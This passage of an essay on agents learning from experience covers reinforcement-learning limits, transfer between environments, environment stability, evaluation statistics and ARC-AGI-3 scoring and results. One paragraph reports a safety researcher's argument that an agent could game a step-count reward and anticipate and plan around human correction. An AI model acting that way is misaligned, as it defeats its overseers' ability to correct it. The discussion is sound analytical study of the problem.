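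A more serious objection is that trial and error may not teach a language model to do anything it couldn't already do. Researchers test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's success rate on a single attempt by 2.1 points. With 64 attempts, however, the model solved 66.7% of the problems before this training and only 63.3% after it.

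For example, suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems. With 64 independent attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises its chance on the first problem to 90% but lowers its chance on the second to zero. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%, but with 64 attempts at each problem, it can now solve only the first.

Trial and error also has trouble getting started on hard problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that the model never succeeds on the problems that most require a new way of reasoning, so it gets no reward to learn from. The paper's remedy is a curriculum. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can reach new solutions by getting better at simple steps and combining them. For example, a model that gets each step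 right 70% of the time will complete a 20-step proof less than once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier problems raises that rate to 95%, it will succeed more than a third of the time. The resulting proof is new, though whether the model has gained a new ability or made an old one more reliable is partly a matter of definition.

Researchers still disagree about how often this happens in language models (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, 2026). Trial and error can go beyond human examples in some settings. AlphaZero, an earlier program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies that changed how people play. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture may be another example, since the models that found it had also trained partly by trial and error. The objection therefore limits what we can assume a particular round of training will achieve, but it doesn't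 show that experience can't take a system beyond human knowledge.

Researchers also disagree about what goals such systems would have. Silver and Sutton propose rewards based on measurements, such as a user's heart rate and daily steps, and the system would adjust these rewards in response to the user's feedback. In a reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a full-time AI safety researcher agrees that learning from experience will lead to superhuman ability but thinks this plan would fail. For example, an agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct bad rewards as problems appear, but the researcher argues that a sufficiently capable agent would foresee the correction and plan around it.

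### Do skills carry over to other environments?

General intelligence includes handling unfamiliar tasks, so practice in one environment should contribute more to it if it also helps in others. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train small language models in one of five digital environments: an online shop, a quiz with a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household described in text, and a simple grid world. Training the larger of their two models in the household raised its success rate there from 27% to 92%. But on average, training that model in one environment raised its scores in the other four by only 3.4 points.

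Results varied widely around this average. Practice with the search quiz raised the larger model's shopping score from 29% to 47%, because the model learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole request into the search box. Practice in the grid world cut the shopping score to 10%. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and the model had come to rely on the list.

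*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model in one environment usually made it worse in others. The researchers started from two versions of a Llama model and trained each in a single environment at a time. Of the 18 scores they report in other environments, 16 fell. For example, training in an online shop cut one version's success rate in a simulated household from 26% to 11%.

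More realistic environments didn't produce more general skills. Training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing a box around a grid, reduced performance in other environments less than training in the simulated household did. The researchers think generality depends on how much information the agent has to sift through and how far ahead it has to plan. To test the first idea, they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the descriptions. One version of the model then scored 25% in the online shop after training on Sokoban with these details, and 15% after training without them. It had scored 34% before any Sokoban training. Four environments are too few to rule out a benefit from realism, as the researchers partly acknowledge by calling their evidence indicative.

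*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents that learn from demonstrations often fail at kinds of task they haven't practised, even in a familiar environment. For example, an agent trained to clean objects might not manage to heat one. Showing the agent records of relevant past attempts helps, especially if it has been trained to use them. That looks more like learning a new task than repeating an old one, although someone has to supply the records.

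Broader training also helps. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026), Szot, Abnar and colleagues generated 64 artificial apps with more than 10,000 functions between them, such as searching for a product or placing an order. They trained 849 models on different selections of tasks and tested them on apps they had never seen. As the amount of training grew, adding new apps and new data to work with helped more than adding new tasks in the same apps. *CompoWorld* (2026) found that training on 1,000 examples from separate environments sometimes left a model slightly worse than before. Training on the same number of examples from combinations of those environments gave higher scores on all four tests, including 33 instead of 13 on a test of office automation.

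The models in both studies learned from recorded examples, not from their own trial and error. The studies are therefore better evidence for training on varied environments than for Silver and Sutton's claim that a system must learn from its own experience.

The environments can also be invented. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) describes agents that learned by trial and error to search for information about a fictional world. They did about as well in a second fictional world that shared no facts with the first, so they had learned how to search and not just memorised the answers. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that agents trained in invented worlds also got better at real search tasks. However, searching a real website is much like searching an invented one, and none of these experiments tested whether practice on a computer helps an agent with physical tasks, such as picking up a wet glass.

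## Why does it matter that an environment is stable?

In the previous section, the model whose chemistry package failed to load found another program and continued from where it had stopped. It could do this because nothing in the sandbox had changed in the meantime. An environment is *stable* if its rules stay the same and its state persists, so that people and agents can inspect, repeat and correct work done in it. People often expect more than this from a stable environment, and some environments have only part of what they expect.

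Suppose an agent has to write a program that works out delivery dates for dishwasher parts. It saves the program in a file and runs a test. An order placed on a Friday, with delivery in two working days, should arrive on Tuesday, but the program answers Sunday. The agent reads the error, realises that the program counts weekends, adds a line to skip them, and runs the same test again. This time the answer is Tuesday. The agent has relied on five properties of its environment:

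1. The *rules are fixed*. The programming language treats the same line in the same way on both runs.
2. The *state persists*. The file is still there, with the new line in it and everything else as it was.
3. *Outcomes are repeatable*. The same program always gives the same date for the same order, so the new answer must be due to the new line.
4. The agent can *reset or undo* things. If the new line had made matters worse, the agent could have restored the old file.
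5. *Nothing changes while the agent thinks*. The error message stays on the screen however long the agent takes over it.

### Taking the properties away

If the rules changed between runs, the agent could fix the program and still fail the test. For example, some software numbers the days of the week from Sunday and some from Monday. If an update switched from one to the other, a line that had correctly skipped weekends would skip the wrong days, and the agent might delete a good fix.

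If the state didn't persist, the agent would have to write the whole program again for every run, and might make a new mistake each time.

Fixed rules don't guarantee repeatable outcomes, as a dice game shows. Suppose the test picked the day of the order at random. The faulty program gives the right date for orders placed from Sunday to Wednesday, so it would pass four times in seven, and it would pass five tests in a row about 6% of the time. The agent could run more tests, but each correction would then take longer to check.

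An agent most needs to be able to undo changes when running a test alters what is being tested. Suppose the agent is correcting a program that cancels orders for out-of-stock parts. The first run cancels the orders, so the second run has none left to cancel, and the agent may conclude that its correction worked even if it didn't. Because the cancellations persist, the agent needs a way to restore the orders before testing again.

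*Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes coding and most other computer use as naturally static until the agent acts. Some simulations of busier settings also stay static between the agent's actions. According to *ARE* (2025), time in the business simulation VendingBench advances only when the agent acts, and customers' purchases arrive in a batch each simulated morning.

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, built three games that continue while the agent is thinking. The agent has to cross a busy road, steer a growing snake towards apples, or cook with a partner. The researchers measured time in tokens so that hardware speed wouldn't affect the results. Each time the model had written a set number of tokens, the game advanced a step, using a default move if the model hadn't chosen one. An agent that planned at length scored an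 average of 0.92 out of 1 with 32,000 tokens per step, but only 0.05 with 4,000. In one game, it crashed the snake into a wall by following a plan made for the snake's earlier position.

Thinking less solved only part of the problem. An agent that kept its reasoning short enough for each step coped with time pressure, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder. The best results came from running a slow model and a fast one together, with the fast one reading the slow one's unfinished reasoning. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may plan well in fewer tokens. But the planning agent clearly could play, since it played well when it had time.

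Zheng et al. (2025), in *Reflex First, Reflect Later*, point out that many simulators freeze while a language model thinks, which makes slow planners look better than they are. Their remedy is to advance the simulator after each decision by

$$F = \lceil t \times \text{FPS} \rceil$$

frames, where $t$ is the number of seconds the model took, FPS is the simulator's frames per second, and the brackets mean rounding up. A model that thinks for 2.5 seconds at 30 frames per second finds that 75 frames have gone by.

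A real kitchen has some of the five properties. Gravity doesn't change, and a plate left in the rack is usually still there in the morning. But nobody can undo breaking a plate, and a glass rolling off the counter keeps moving while an agent decides what to do. So it is often easier to try things, check them and correct them on a computer than in a kitchen. An agent that does well with an undo button and unlimited time may therefore do badly without them.

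### Using the environment to think

A predictable environment can also reduce how much an agent has to work out in its head. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied people playing Tetris, a game in which players turn and shift falling shapes to fit them together. An L-shaped piece has four orientations, so if players decided where to put it before turning it, they would press the rotate button 1.5 times on average. They actually pressed it more often, and sometimes began before the whole piece was on the screen.

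Kirsh and Maglio's explanation is that turning a piece is easier than imagining it turned. A player needs perhaps 200 milliseconds to decide to press the button, which can then turn the piece in about 100. Turning the piece mentally takes roughly 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, judging by a pilot study of three players. They call such a move an *epistemic action*, meaning a physical action whose main purpose is to make thinking faster, easier or more reliable. A *pragmatic action* is one that brings the goal closer. A player may even move a piece sideways and back again, and learn enough by doing so to make up for the lost time.

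The agent with the delivery program can do much the same. It can add a line that prints the date at each step, read the output to find which step introduced the weekend date, and then delete the line, leaving the program as it was. This works because printing a date doesn't change it, just as the Tetris button always turns a piece by the same amount. The environment doesn't need all five properties. For example, Tetris pieces keep falling while the player thinks, so an extra press is worthwhile if it saves a second.

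Researchers disagree about how much experts do this. Maglio and Kirsh, in *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, reported that players reversed more of their own moves as they improved. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, analysed 173 games by 59 players, some of them tournament winners, and found that such moves were rare among the best. They estimated that the players in the earlier research were still at the lower end of this range of skill after 20 hours of practice. They also warned that a player who reverses a move may simply have had a better idea. Their version of the game showed each piece in full from the start, so it left out the early rotations that Kirsh and Maglio thought most clearly epistemic. By their loosest criterion, reversed moves became more common among weaker players as they improved, and then less common.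 Acting on the environment may therefore help people learn a skill that they later perform mostly in their heads.

Memory is harder to do without. Otto's notebook, described in the first section, comes from Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998). They think an entry in it can count as one of his beliefs, and they list four features that make this plausible. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when its information is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he wrote it down because he accepted it at the time. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary. They concede that there might be a problem if the notebook were often missing when he needed it.

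An agent's files must persist to be easily available, and trusting them is sensible only if nobody else alters them. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto whose notebook gives the museum's address as 51st Street instead of 53rd. The twin walks to the wrong street, although he is the same as Otto inside his skin. Someone who edited an agent's notes could misdirect it in the same way.

The files change what the agent can do, whether or not they belong to its mind. In one of Cheng and colleagues' sessions, a model had to find facts in long industry reports. It searched them for the word "infringement", opened only the lines around one of the matches, and then wrote a script to extract the rest. It could leave most of the text unread because the text would still be there if it needed it.

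The same persistence can spoil a test. If an agent leaves a note on how it solved a task, and the note is still there when an evaluator runs the task again, the second result will mainly measure whether the agent can read and follow the note.

### Repeating and inspecting a test

Evaluators can avoid this with a *snapshot*, a saved copy of the environment's whole state. For example, before every attempt, *Mage-VL-Cowork* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a fresh copy of a website's database, made from a read-only original.

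Evaluators can repeat chance events by fixing the *random seed*. Programs usually calculate random-looking numbers from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed shuffles a pack of cards into the same order every time. The agent may still act differently when the environment's seed is fixed, because language models also choose their words partly at random. Wen and colleagues therefore combined eight seeds for the game with four for the model, which made 32 runs of each agent in each setting.

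Starting an agent repeatedly from the same state also shows how reliable it is. In *LIBERO-Agent*, Diao, Chen and colleagues (2026) start a simulated robot arm three times from the same state in every task. For most tasks, the agent passes only if it succeeds all three times. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt would pass about half the time.

*Replay* means recording an agent's actions and running them again. If the rules and the random seed are fixed, this reproduces everything that happened, and the evaluator can stop at any point to examine the environment. On a live website, the page may have changed since the recording, so a recorded click may land on an advert instead of its original target.

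*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the interactive version of Chollet's puzzles, gives a good example of how developers can use these tools to check a test before anyone takes it. Each environment is a small game on a grid of coloured squares. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Nothing happens between their turns, and some games have an undo button. The developers checked the games in three main ways:

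1. They replayed recordings of known wins and losses to confirm that the software reproduced them exactly.
2. They had a program choose actions at random for up to a million steps, to find crashes and levels that could be won by luck.
3. They mapped the states a player could reach, as a graph in which each point is a state and each arrow is an action leading from one state to another.

To build the graph, the software tries the available actions from the starting state, then from each new state it reaches. It calculates a short fingerprint, called a *hash*, from each state's contents, so it can recognise a state it has already reached by another route. For example, going up and then left may lead to the same state as going left and then up. Some games have too many states to map completely, but even a partial graph can put limits on the chance that random play will win.

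The developers required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. Suppose a level has four buttons, the player must press a particular sequence, and any mistake ends the game. Six presses would be too few, because random play would succeed once in $4^6 = 4{,}096$ attempts, but seven would be enough, at once in 16,384. In the first level of one public game, the chance of a random win is exactly 1 in 355, well over the limit. But first levels serve as tutorials, and the designers accept an occasional lucky win there.

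A model may win a level by more than luck and still not understand the game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports an audit of 160 replays and the reasoning the models wrote as they played. In one game, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 won the first level in 37 actions while wrongly reasoning that a click teleported its character, a mistake that didn't prevent a win on that level. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept clicking targets and never recovered. No one could have detected its misunderstanding from the first level's score alone.

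The recordings are better evidence of what a model did than of why it did it. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its actions. GPT-5.5 also returned no written reasoning under the standard test, so ARC Prize had to run it in a separate mode designed to elicit explanations.

### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose a developer changes an agent and wants to know whether its success rate has risen from 50% to 60%. The number of runs needed for each version is approximately

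$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times V}{(0.60 - 0.50)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, so if the two versions were equally good, the developer would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, so the developer would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. $V$ measures how much the results vary by chance. If all the runs are independent, $V = 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.49$, and the developer needs about 385 runs of each version.

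In a stable environment, the developer can do better by starting both versions from the same states and comparing them pair by pair. Some starting states are hard for any agent and some are easy, and in a paired comparison these differences largely cancel out. Imagine that the results are as follows:

| | Old version succeeds | Old version fails |
|---|---|---|
| New version succeeds | 45% | 15% |
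| New version fails | 5% | 35% |

The success rates are still 60% and 50%, but $V$ is now the variance of the difference within a pair, $0.15 + 0.05 - 0.10^2 = 0.19$, so the developer needs only about 150 runs of each version.

Pairing saves more runs when the same starting states are hard for both versions. It hardly helps if most of the variation comes from the model's own random choices. The starting states also need to vary, because a developer who runs both versions 385 times from a single state will learn a great deal about that state but little about the others.

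### Websites that change

Paired comparisons are difficult on live websites because the second agent may not see the same pages as the first. Tasks also go out of date. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress*, checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023, and found that 47% were invalid or had recorded solutions that no longer worked. They built a new test, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and promised to replace any tasks that expired. But *WebHarbor* (2026) reports that bot detection blocked about 38% of those tasks. In WebVoyager, another test on live sites, 22% of tasks were out of date.

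An agent's score can therefore fall when nothing about the agent has changed. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) adds that results depend on where and when the test runs and on temporary changes to a site's servers. As a partial remedy, *RMSWeb* (2026) describes moving the dates in flight and hotel tasks into the future and testing all the models in the same period. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) describes a plan to check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals and to archive every old version of the test. Archiving a test doesn't preserve the websites, though, so it may still be impossible to repeat an old result.

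The more thorough solution is to copy the websites. For *WebHarbor*, 57 volunteers spent about five months using coding agents to build working copies of 153 sites, which evaluators can run offline and reset. More than a third of its 3,518 tasks make lasting changes, such as bookings and purchases. A real hotel would probably not allow 385 test bookings. Much like the agent with the delivery program, the coding agents attempted a task on the copy, found the first thing missing, added it, reset the site and ran the whole task again.

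Copies have their own faults. In a pilot study of 26 sites, 13 had visual defects, such as pictures that didn't match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow features, such as buttons that did nothing. Coding agents often overlooked these problems, so people compared each copy with the original, usually in two or three rounds of an hour or two each. A copy can also make a task too easy. If a shop stocks only one spray arm, an agent can't order the wrong one, so the builders kept plausible alternatives that don't quite fit the request.

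Some evidence suggests that the copies are realistic enough to be useful. A small model trained in them did about as well as leading open-source agents on live sites. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) hosts its own versions of the sites that hold the information for its tasks, but lets agents search the rest of the web. This keeps the essential information the same, although two agents may still get different search results.

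### When a test is too stable

If an evaluator can replay a run, someone can also cheat by replaying recorded moves. To demonstrate this, the developers of ARC-AGI-3 released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by repeating moves that people had made. The program would be useless in a game it had no recording of. Official scores therefore come from 110 private games, which the developers designed to be unlike the public ones.

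Live websites don't prevent shortcuts either. Xue and colleagues built a crude agent that typed a query into Google, opened one of the results and looked for the answer. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks without doing anything else on the sites.

Practice in one environment can also leave an agent worse in others, as in the experiments in the previous section. Even a redesign of the same website can lower an agent's scores. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs based on different eras of the web. The tasks and the information stayed the same, so differences in scores came from the design. A model that saw screenshots with the clickable parts labelled completed 2.6% of the tasks on the oldest design and 21.4% on the fourth. When the same model read the pages' code instead, its scores varied only between 20.4%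 and 27.8%.

Ishmam and Marino also trained models on some designs and tested them on others. The table shows the percentage of tasks that one small model, Qwen-3 4B, completed on each design when given a text outline of the page.

| Designs used in training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Only 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
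| Only 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on the oldest design barely raised the model's score on that design and roughly halved its score on the fifth. An evaluator who tested only on the oldest design would have seen a slight improvement and missed the drop. Training on five designs raised the model's score even on the sixth, which it hadn't practised on. But this training also included about five times as many examples, so the variety of designs may not explain all of the improvement.

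*TimeWarp* suggests a sensible compromise, which is to vary the environment on purpose and record how. The agent can't tell in advance which design it will face, but the environment is still stable enough for the evaluator, who can give the next agent exactly the same design. Faults and deadlines can work the same way. *Gaia2* (2026) describes simulated apps whose functions change and whose services fail partway through a task. In one task, the agent has three minutes to watch for messages from colleagues and order a cab. Wen and colleagues' games are also repeatable, although they never wait for the player.

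Planned variation includes only the changes that somebody thought of, and it takes work to build. *WebForge* (2026) argues that no existing web test is at once highly realistic, repeatable and easy to expand. A developer choosing between two agents should probably compare them on varied copies of websites, where 150 paired runs may be enough. The developer can then try the better agent on live sites to see how it handles surprises. Evaluators of physical robots have less choice, because the light and the exact position of a plate vary regardless.

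## What does an interactive test measure that a written test does not?

Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are useful for comparing written and interactive tests because they include both. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are written tests. In March 2026, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, which consists of 135 small games. All three are supposed to test how a system handles problems it hasn't seen before.

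A written puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair follows from the first by an unstated rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, and the model has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The model gets all its evidence at the start and can't look for more.

In ARC-AGI-3, the model sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click a square. The prompt tells the model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it should reply with its next action. It doesn't explain what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players need only basic expectations, for example that objects persist and that some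 fall.

*ARC-AGI-3*, the paper that introduced the games, lists four abilities they test. In one game that ARC Prize analysed, the player has to recreate a pattern by turning a bucket and dipping it in paint, which takes all four:

1. *Exploration* means getting information by acting. The player presses a key and sees the bucket turn.
2. *Modelling* means turning observations into rules that predict what will happen. The player works out that the bucket's position determines which side gets the paint.
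3. *Goal-setting* means working out what to aim for. The player guesses that the pattern in the corner is there to be copied.
4. *Planning and execution* means choosing a series of turns and dips, and changing it if something goes wrong.

The written puzzles mainly test modelling, since they supply the evidence and the goal is always to produce the right grid. The term "goal-setting" overstates the third ability. The player has to discover what counts as winning, but ARC Prize has already told it to win. Weinbaum and Veitas would want more than this, because they think general intelligence starts with forming one's own problems.

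### How the scoring works

A program that tries everything will eventually win some levels without understanding them. The winner of a preview competition in 2025 was a neural network that completed 18 levels by learning which actions would change the picture and searching through as many as it could. ARC-AGI-3 therefore scores players on how few actions they need, compared with people playing the game for the first time. Thinking doesn't count as an action, however long it takes.

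For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and uses the median as the human baseline. If $h_l$ is the baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ is the number of actions the agent took, the agent's score for that level, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Official runs stop at five times the baseline, to limit costs. The score for a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, is

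$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being quick on the others. The second term is a weighted average in which the fifth level counts five times as much as the first level. The total score is the average over all games.

Suppose an agent completes three levels of a five-level game:

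| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 2/15 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 3/15 | 5.0% |
| 4 | any | not completed | 0 | 4/15 | 0% |
| 5 | any | not completed | 0 | 5/15 | 0% |

The agent scores 15%, although it completed 60% of the levels. Even if it had matched the baseline on all three levels it completed, it would have scored only 40%. An agent can therefore win a few levels and still score very low. For example, Opus 4.7 scored 2.04% on the game in which it won a level while misunderstanding what a click did.

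The formula in the paper is slightly different. It caps the ratio $h_l/a_l$ at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 132%, whereas the paper's text and the current scoring page both give the maximum as 115%. Under the current rule, an agent that reached the maximum on the first four of five levels could take about 20% more actions than the human baseline on the last level and still score 100% overall. Under the paper's formula, it could take 68% more. A perfect score therefore doesn't strictly mean that the agent matched the human baseline on every level under either rule, although ARC Prize has described it that way.

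### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human score means that somebody completed each game, not that the average person can win every game. ARC Prize had about ten members of the public try each game, and kept only the games in which at least two of them completed every level.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed 145 of their 342 attempts at the 25 public games, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game completed it, but only 2 of 14 completed another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI was explaining its own model's low scores, but the estimate seems reasonable given how many people didn't finish.

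People could probably have done better if they had cared more. They got $5 for each game they completed, and the median failed attempt lasted about six minutes, although they had at least 20 minutes. On the other hand, the baseline leaves out everyone who failed. Only the better players reach the last levels, so on those levels an agent is compared with them rather than with typical people.

ARC Prize's contrast between humans at 100% and AI at 0.26% uses two different measures. The 100% is the share of games that at least one person could finish, while the 0.26% is an efficiency score. It would have been fairer to compare the 0.26% with a human score of about 48%, though this is only approximate because it comes from the public games. ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the private games used to score leading models, while its earlier paper described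 them as easier. A forum commenter, momom2, called the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its measures to get the result it wanted. That seems too harsh, because models were doing far worse than people.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC Prize released the games, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026. Later that month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's next model. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's method of managing the model's memory. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100%.

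ARC Prize's *Results* also lists scores on the written puzzles. Here are six of the models:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17 October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
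| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

These models score within four points of each other on ARC-AGI-1 but range from under 3% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. This is partly because ARC-AGI-1 has become too easy to separate good models. However, ARC-AGI-2 still left some room for higher scores, and GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 were only 2.5 points apart on it. Evidently, a model that can find a rule in examples someone else has chosen can't necessarily find the rules of a game by playing it.

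However, the table exaggerates the jump from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 because the two models used different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives 7.8% and 62.7% as the like-for-like scores. That is still a big improvement in two months.

Some of the improvement might come from practice on similar games. The paper reports that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of the colours while solving a written puzzle, although the numbering wasn't in the prompt. This suggests that its training data included a lot of ARC puzzles. Developers could also generate thousands of games like the public ones and train models on them. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different, which should reduce the benefit of such practice but may not remove it. By Chollet's definition, a given score indicates less intelligence if the model has had this practice.

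### Remembering what happened

A written test rarely measures whether a system can build on its own discoveries over hundreds of steps. ARC-AGI-3 measures this, but the result depends heavily on what the harness lets the model remember.

OpenAI found that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, leaving the model only its earlier moves and some brief notes. Once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. The model therefore had to work out the same game repeatedly. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material instead of losing it, which OpenAI calls *compaction*. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced roughly a sixth as much text.

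ARC Prize found an even larger difference when it tested GPT-6 Astra on private games. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's memory management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

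With the standard harness, more reasoning effort usually helped a lot, presumably because the model had to reconstruct its understanding before each move. When it could keep its earlier reasoning, effort hardly mattered. However, with the standard harness, the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because without private reasoning it thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. This result could also be chance, since ARC Prize reports single runs.

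TNW's headline overstates the harness's role in the 99.9% score. OpenAI's settings are available to any developer and weren't made for these games. They let the model remember its own thoughts, as human testers could, so in that respect the higher score came from conditions closer to the ones people had. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future general intelligence should manage with it. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

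A harness can also supply strategies. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87, but the model scored 0% on another game, BP35, with or without the harness. Only 2 of 14 people completed BP35. *ARC-AGI-3* presents these results as evidence that specially built harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The BP35 result supports that, but the paper doesn't name TR87 as one of the three games the researchers targeted, so this harness may have carried over to one new game and not another.

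Chollet's rule, as reported by The Decoder, allows general settings that are available to every customer but not harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. That seems sensible, although it may be hard to tell the two apart. For example, advice to test one key at a time would help in almost any unfamiliar game, but it would also spare the model some of the exploring.

### Fewer moves than people

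At maximum effort and with OpenAI's memory management, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected even successful models to need more exploration than people. Instead, leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person.

This is good evidence that Astra can learn a new game from little experience of it, but not that it learns cheaply, because the score doesn't count how much Astra thinks. The run cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus bonuses.

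### What replays reveal

A final score also doesn't show where an agent went wrong. In the bucket game, Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the bucket by its fourth move, and by its sixth it had seen another key dip the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan and scored 0%. Opus had explored successfully but failed at modelling, yet a model that pressed no keys would have got the same score.

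GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had similar official scores, 0.43% and 0.18%, but ARC Prize found that they tended to fail in opposite ways. Opus generally committed to a theory too soon, while GPT-5.5 had trouble committing to any, and a developer would want to fix these problems differently. In a game where objects move as mirror images, Opus recognised the mirror almost at once and won the first level. On the second, it discovered that it could move the mirror line, but then began relying on rules it had made up, such as one about punching holes. GPT-5.5 also mentioned the mirror, but kept comparing the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong, and never settled on a theory.

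In the replays, GPT-6 Astra kept short, code-like notes on where the objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next. In a separate harness that included a sandbox, it wrote programs for the games. For a maze with guards, it started with a program that found routes, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

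Richens and colleagues had to infer an agent's model of its environment from its choices. Part of Astra's model of the game is in files, which an evaluator can run to check whether they predict the game correctly. But Astra had a sandbox for writing and running those files, while the human testers didn't have a notepad.

### What the games leave out

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic, so a player who presses a key once has learned what it does in that state. The agent with the website and the status light needed about 20 trials because the website also failed at random. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether an agent can distinguish cause from chance in this way.

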